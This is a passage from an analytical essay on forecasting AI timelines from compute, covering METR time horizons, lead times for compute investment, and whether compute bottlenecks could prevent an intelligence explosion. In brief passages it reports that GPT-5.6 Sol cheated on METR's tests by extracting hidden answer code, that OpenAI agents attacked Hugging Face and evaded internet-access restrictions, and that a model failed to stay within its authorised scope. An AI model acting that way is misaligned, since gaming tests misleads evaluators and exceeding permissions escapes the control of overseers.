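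Moravec mistakenly treated a necessary amount of hardware as nearly sufficient. But Yudkowsky's objection also applies in the other direction, since an unexpected method could need far less compute than any biological anchor. His argument is a good reason to widen the distribution, but it doesn't provide a better distribution.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he used the method to bound timelines, and that it couldn't pinpoint them. This is a reasonable defence, but the method gives at most a latest date. If repeating evolution's computation would certainly produce intelligence, then 10⁴¹ operations is enough and sets that limit, assuming that somebody pays for the run and knows how to set it up. An earliest date would require knowing how much compute is necessary, which none of the anchors establishes.

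The lifetime anchor, the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP of computation in a human childhood and youth, illustrates the difference. By the rough estimate given earlier, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some twenty times as much. It didn't transform the world, so 10²⁴ FLOP wasn't enough with the methods of 2023. That doesn't refute Cotra, who gave this anchor little weight, and 10²⁴ FLOP might still be enough with better methods.

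### A threshold taken from text

Matthew Barnett's *A Compute-Based Framework for Thinking About the Future of AI* (2023) relies on scaling laws for language instead of biology. It builds on a method that Barnett developed with Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI, which estimates how much text a model could write before a good judge noticed that it wasn't human. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, and on average the amount depends on how far the model's loss is above the lowest possible loss. So, roughly,

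length before detection ∝ 1 / (loss − lowest possible loss)

Halving the excess loss doubles the length of text a model can convincingly imitate. In the formula from the Chinchilla paper, the excess loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so each doubling of length takes about 90 times as much compute. A forecaster then has to decide what length is enough. A model that could convincingly imitate months of a scientist's work could presumably do the scientist's job.

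This also gives an amount of compute that might be sufficient, though it is probably too high, because a model can do useful work without being a perfect mimic. A forecast based on loss alone would also have missed the improvement from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was far more capable at nearly the same pre-training loss.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much computing power the companies in the scenario would have.

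Dean started from the supply of chips. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many, with production limited mainly by advanced packaging and the fast memory that AI chips need. Multiplied together, these rates would make the world's stock of compute grow about 2.25-fold a year. He also expected the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

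Dean's supply forecast looks accurate. He projected that the computing power of the chips made each year would rise from the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100s in 2024 to 60 million in 2027, or 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's later estimate for chips sold is 2.5-fold a year. His revenue forecast was too low. He expected the leading company's annualized revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026, but a source cited by Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*, said that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

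The scenario's dates, however, came from estimates of how soon AI could automate coding and research, and how much faster research would then go, rather than from the stock of chips. Dean expected that by late 2027 the leading company would use about 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for generating training data. A forecaster could therefore predict the company's stock of chips correctly and still be wrong about the size of its training runs, or about what it learned from its experiments.

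### From compute to time horizons

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. This did not require an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI. In their two equations, given earlier, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of methods, and improvement in methods depends on experimental compute.

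Their first step is to turn the first equation into growth rates:

growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of methods)

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same.

The second step uses the earlier result that methods end up growing at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. The reason is that methods improve at a yearly rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is experimental compute and A is the quality of methods, and this rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of the company's research compute, then

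growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates. In the model, this means s must have stayed constant, which happens only if the horizon is a power of effective compute. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these figures, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and the better methods found with ten times as much experimental compute lengthen it another 2.7 times, for a total of 7.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the benefit of compute therefore comes from research, and a test that only compares the sizes of training runs would miss that part.

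The comparison of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, described earlier, tests whether s is constant. It used 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

The largest models may have levelled off because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the largest one with little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the single slope explained 95%. This fits the theory, but also fits other theories in which s is constant.

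The remaining curvature matters a lot for dates. If s falls as compute grows, each further increase in the horizon takes more compute than the last, so a slowdown causes longer delays. When Whitfill and colleagues refitted the model to allow for this, the delay before AI systems could complete week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which automated research speeds itself up on a fixed stock of chips, so the forecast applies only while a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits progress.

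### What METR has measured since

OpenAI's projected compute growth doesn't slow until about 2028, so in the model, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months until then. The third column of the table extends that rate from GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours in August 2025.

| Model | Date | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4.5 hours | About 6 hours |
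| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 6 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 8 hours | 11 to over 270 hours |

All four estimates are higher than the forecast, although the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours. Whitfill and colleagues fitted their trend only to OpenAI models, so the two Claude models test it less directly, but the OpenAI models also exceeded it. The forecast was already too low well before the slowdown in compute that it was meant to study.

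It's much harder to tell how far ahead these models are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people 8 hours or less. METR has since enlarged the set, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the test can no longer measure it.

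Cheating is another cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's very wide range. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on which attempts METR counts as cheating and how it scores them, and METR doesn't consider any figure in the range reliable.

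Even a precise horizon on these tasks might be a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means AI can do most 16-hour jobs, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI is improving, because METR gives old and new models the same kind of task.

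Data from inside the laboratories suggest that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's results imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates their 80% horizon, the length of real research task they complete 80% of the time. His estimate is about 9 minutes at Google and, after correcting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that extrapolating METR's results gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure. That difference is five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

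Naam also argues that this gap is growing, because real-world performance is improving much more slowly than the forecasts predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that partly support him. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

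These figures can be used to estimate a horizon if success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve, as METR assumes. The length of task that the agents complete half the time then rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. But the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because they use only two points for each date, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of those points on both dates. They suggest that Naam is right about reliable work, but that AI's ability to sometimes complete a long task has been growing almost as fast as METR's charts imply.

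On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If their growth rates differ in real work, a forecaster has to decide how reliable an AI system must be to cause the jump. A mathematician can use a system that finds a proof one time in five if checking proofs is easy, but a company that wants to leave an agent alone for a week probably can't accept that success rate.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.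 Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a forecast based only on tasks that a computer can score could predict automated research too early.

### Can anyone forecast the compute path?

Forecasting a date from compute also requires predicting compute itself. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving as they had since 2018. Cotra had to guess what share of the economy someone would be willing to spend on compute.

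Compute growth is somewhat predictable because large increases require physical construction, which companies must plan years ahead. In *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* (2025), Epoch AI estimates how long these increases take at different scales of investment.

| Compute investment | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
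| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps, waiting for the results of each before paying for the next, so longer lead times slow growth as well as delay it. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to around 2035.

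The effect on training runs could come later. Epoch AI thought companies might keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. It also said lead times might lengthen only half as fast as it estimated. xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas one to two years was more usual.

The timeline for one of Epoch AI's own examples has already changed. In 2025, Epoch cited late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site, with a capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts. By 2026, it expected the site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would take 2 to 2.6 gigawatts at the 550 to 700 watts per H100-equivalent that Dean projects for those years. If both figures describe the same site, Meta would have more capacity than planned about two years early. Forecasts can therefore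 be years off even for a building whose plans are public, though one site doesn't refute the general pattern.

Spending plans have also risen faster than a gradual, wait-and-see approach would suggest. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than in 2025. By July, Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans again. Not all of this money goes on AI, and planned spending doesn't guarantee working data centres, but there was no sign yet of investors pausing to wait for returns.

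Forecasts based on chip supply can't predict when a company will decide to leave chips idle or use them for something else. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and running its most capable models with tools.

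Short pauses hardly affect a long-range forecast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause makes the horizon on a given date about 8% shorter. A year-long pause would make it one-eighth as long. Few of the forecasts described here include any probability of such a pause, though the forecasters usually mention that they assume there won't be one.

When a company withholds a finished model, a forecast of when the model would exist can be right while a forecast of when the public could use it is wrong. For example, Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A trend based only on public models can also understate the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential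 RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the company's progress. METR's newer estimate, which included more unreleased models, was 1.9-fold.

### Why AI Futures stopped starting from compute

The AI Futures Project now bases its dates mainly on what AI systems can do and how people use them, as measured by time horizons, coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) and AI companies' revenue. Its model still includes compute as a limit on training and experiments, but the project doesn't start from an estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI.

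These measures have the advantage of capturing progress from any source. When OpenAI taught a model to reason, the time horizon rose, even though pre-training compute barely changed. Forecasters can also observe these measures without knowing how much compute the leading models of 2026 used, which their developers haven't published. In a passage that Witkin quotes, the AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

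This approach still needs a threshold, now measured in hours of work. Suppose, for illustration, that the best horizon is 16 hours and that automating a programmer's job takes a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The threshold is then seven doublings away, which takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 49 months if it doubles every seven. If the job requires a horizon of ten working years, the date is another 13 to 23 months later.

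Coding uplift affects the speed of progress more directly. In the earlier example of a threshold three orders of magnitude away, compute grew 5-fold a year, methods improved 3-fold a year, and developers reached the threshold in 2.55 years. If AI doubled the speed of research on methods, methods would improve 9-fold a year and developers would reach the threshold in 1.8 years. Revenue is a useful check because customers rarely keep paying for a system that only does well on tests. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt new tools, so it measures capability only indirectly.

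The dates produced this way haven't been stable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI that automates coding | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| February 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2029 to 2032 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't all comparable, but the forecast for superintelligence moved back by more than six years in eight months. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the December change to limits on power, data centres and chips that the project had added to its model. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote in their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that they made the change mainly because they now expected research to speed up less before AI could fully automate coding.

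In February 2026 the project graded its original scenario, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace. But by November Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration as fast as the project now saw.

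A change in compute growth can't explain a reversal like that. The main reason Lifland and his colleagues gave was METR's report on Anthropic, published that month, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster compute growth hadn't caused the acceleration and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

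If METR is right, the forecasts of late 2025 went wrong on the rate at which methods improve, as Cotra's had. Whitfill and colleagues had tied that rate to compute, and the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up that improvement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, part of the error was in forecasting those inputs. Outsiders can't easily check either account, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

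## Will compute still be necessary when AI systems do the research?

If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, methods might improve so fast that capability jumps even though the stock of chips hardly grows. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues think this might not happen, because good ideas may become harder to find or research may run short of something that better software can't supply. It could well run short of compute for experiments. The evidence so far suggests that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show that research can do without more compute.

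### Adding researchers without adding chips

AI research needs both labour and compute. People or AI systems think of ideas, write code and interpret results, while chips run the experiments that show which ideas work. Suppose a laboratory used AI systems to get a hundred times as many researchers, but had no more chips for experiments. The new researchers might learn far more from each experiment by designing it better, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

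Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe these possibilities with a standard economic formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

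The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and compute doesn't, with γ set at one half.

| Growth in labour | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.46-fold | 1.41-fold | 1.33-fold |
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 266-fold | 32-fold | 2.0-fold |

When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and a hundred times as much labour gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the same labour gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. With compute fixed, no amount of extra labour can raise that figure above 2, but doubling the compute raises it to 3.9.

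The cases are hard to tell apart at first, because doubling labour raises effort by 33% to 46% in all three. An early speedup from AI is therefore poor evidence about whether compute will limit progress later, when there is a hundred times as much AI labour.

### From faster research to an explosion

Whitfill and Wu use the formula to work out when better methods would lead to still better ones at an ever faster rate. In their model, the quality of methods, A, improves at the rate

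dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ accounts for ideas becoming easier or harder to find as methods improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The feedback comes through labour, because better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. L therefore grows with A even if nobody buys more hardware.

Whether methods improve explosively depends heavily on σ, which determines whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, an explosion occurs when φ + λ is greater than 1. If they are complements, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, for example, the sum is 1.1, so there is an explosion if the inputs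 are substitutes, but the growth rate falls over time if they are complements.

### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests compute can easily replace labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

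They then tried a version that counts experiments near the scale of the latest models instead of raw operations. Researchers may learn little about training a 2024 model from an experiment that was large in 2016, so the compute they need should grow with the size of the largest training runs. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

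The estimates disagree because the first version uses the price of an operation and the second uses the price of a full-scale experiment. If the price of an operation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, they were moving towards an input that had become cheaper, as one would expect with substitutes. In the second, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

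The second version makes more sense to me as a description of research, but the data can hardly test it.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also means that once they control for training compute, compute per researcher varies only with headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different Epoch AI estimate, that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but it would if the true ratio changed over the decade.

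Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the compute. Such a study would help, but the table shows that doubling the labour would hardly distinguish the cases. The teams would need about ten times as much labour, which is expensive with people but may be feasible with AI agents.

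### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to get around the uncertainty about σ by estimating how strong the feedback is now. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This happens in their model if

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from methods > 1

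The first term is the growth rate of the efficiency of methods divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume both grow about 3-fold a year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate the third term at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so making methods about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point.

The second term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher must make research at least about 15% more productive. Methods would then become 15% better, which would raise the score by another point, and so on.

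The paper has almost no direct evidence for this term, so it relies on a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still doubtful that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

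Feedback of this strength can still more than double the eventual gain from each improvement. At 9% per point, a gain of one point leads to another 0.6, then about 0.35, and the total approaches 2.4 points. But progress can't keep accelerating unless people or chips are added.

The 9% may be too high. The Decoder reports that the fourfold figure is the median answer in a survey of 130 employees, and that Anthropic thinks the real gain is a little lower. The figure is also an estimate of what staff produce, and research needs compute as well. If labour has a weight of one half and σ is 1, making staff four times as productive doubles research effort, a rise of about 4% per point.

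But the latest models may raise productivity much more per point than earlier ones did. If productivity rose from two to four times its original level over the last four points, the gain was 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Anson Ho's best guess for all of training is that methods improve 10-fold a year. If that is right and research inputs still grow 3-fold, the return to research is about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. Their conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use.

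Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total compute needed falls by only 49.5%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of training much faster than others, so they think temporary "growth spurts" are likely. If the best methods work only in large runs, a shortage of training compute could also end a spurt.

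### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined data on unreleased models, training compute and spending on AI agents. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, says they also interviewed about 15 key employees and wrote about 100 pages. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

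METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9-fold using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

METR found that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing several-fold a year, as it has across the industry, and contributing as much as before.

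Suppose compute used to provide two-thirds of Anthropic's progress and better methods the other third. If total progress doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, methods would now contribute four times as much as before, which is more than compute and methods used to contribute together. But progress might still slow sharply without more chips, because researchers use chips to find better methods.

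The finding also covers only training compute. AI agents run on chips too, so replacing human labour with AI labour increases the need for inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that speeds up research without larger training runs can therefore still use much more compute.

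METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because employees answered informal polls with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample.

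Taken at face value, the two figures fit the complements case well. In the table above, ten times as much labour gives only 1.8 times as much research effort when σ is 0.5. But the same pattern would appear if employees overestimated their productivity. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in training compute, experimental compute, data or methods over the next 12 months, which counts against the complements case. It isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

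The doubling could also be an overestimate, because the index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, arguing that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

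### What OpenAI's researchers would trade

In its November report, OpenAI says that by October its agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks of two to four hours, twice the share in March. It puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training staff had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Since August 2025, OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI estimates that the industry has gained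 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, a much smaller difference than the change at Anthropic, though the two companies' indices may not be comparable.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

These answers imply a much smaller benefit than the 12-fold figure from Anthropic. Even if a team's output were proportional to its compute, agents that exactly made up for losing 30% of that compute would raise output by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43%. If σ is 1, the two median answers are consistent with each other when compute has a weight of 0.59, and the agents then raise output by only about 23%. The question was hypothetical, and people may dislike trading away colleagues or chips. But it made them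 compare agents with something valuable, which the polls at Anthropic apparently didn't.

The answers also suggest that compute is scarce, since researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips. They aren't enough to estimate σ, which would require asking the same question of teams with very different amounts of compute and labour.

OpenAI has also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers were using Codex more at the time and more compute was becoming available, so we can't tell which caused the record. OpenAI expects that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

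### Naam's objection

Naam argues that AI systems are much worse at real research than the forecasts of an explosion assume. He compares benchmark-based estimates of their 80% horizon with his own estimates from real tasks, and finds a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google.

Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, but an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the benchmark-based estimates by ten still leaves them three or four times too long. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work.

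His evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will soon run a laboratory by themselves. It is a much weaker reason to doubt METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff told METR that research was going faster mainly with AI assistance, and an unreliable assistant can still be useful. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task at which it succeeds 46% of the time, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The average time falls from 180 minutes to about 117. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is about 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

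Naam also says that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published little. His findings and METR's could both be right if models are improving rapidly on well-specified tasks and slowly on messy ones. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

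The messy tasks could then become the bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks are complements, and better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If that share falls slowly, human work limits the pace of research no matter how many chips there are. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar point about programming. If the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck and takes half their time, even infinitely fast coding can't more than double the code they produce. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had Claude Code. So either the bottleneck isn't strict, or much of the extra code has little value.

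### If compute remains the bottleneck, and if it doesn't

If labour and compute are strong complements, automating research gives a limited boost, and then progress depends on the growth of compute again. Reading (b), that each new record takes more training compute than earlier systems used, would still largely hold. Compute-based forecasts would still work, but their dates would be somewhat too late. In the earlier example of a threshold three orders of magnitude away, doubling the speed of research on methods brings the date forward by about nine months. Forecasters would still need to predict the supply of chips.

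If the two are substitutes and the feedback passes the threshold, a developer could break its own record repeatedly without a larger training run, and reading (b) would be false. Reading (a), that compute is necessary with the methods available at the time, would still be true, but the requirement could fall so quickly that neither companies nor regulators could plan around it. Reading (c), that every possible method needs some minimum amount of compute, would be unaffected. The developer would still need a large stock of chips to run its AI researchers, but that stock wouldn't have to grow.

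Errors in estimating the compute requirement would then matter less to the forecast date. Suppose compute stays flat, methods take a year to become ten times as efficient, and each further tenfold gain takes half as long as the one before. A thousandfold gain takes 21 months. If the forecaster has underestimated the compute requirement by a factor of a thousand, developers need a millionfold gain, which takes less than three months longer. At a steady tenfold a year, the same mistake would make the forecast three years too early. During an explosion, a forecaster could therefore be very wrong about the compute requirement and nearly right about the date, but only if they knew when the acceleration started and how fast it was building.

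Between these extremes, AI could speed up research considerably while still relying on growing amounts of compute. This fits the evidence of late 2026 best, though Anthropic's redactions make it hard to be confident. It would be hard to distinguish this case from the start of an explosion, because compute would grow in both, as companies with better models earn more and spend much of it on chips. To tell them apart, one would need to see how quickly a leading laboratory's models improve while its total compute, including the compute that runs its agents, stays flat for a year or so. If the models kept setting records at the same pace, growth in compute would no longer be necessary.
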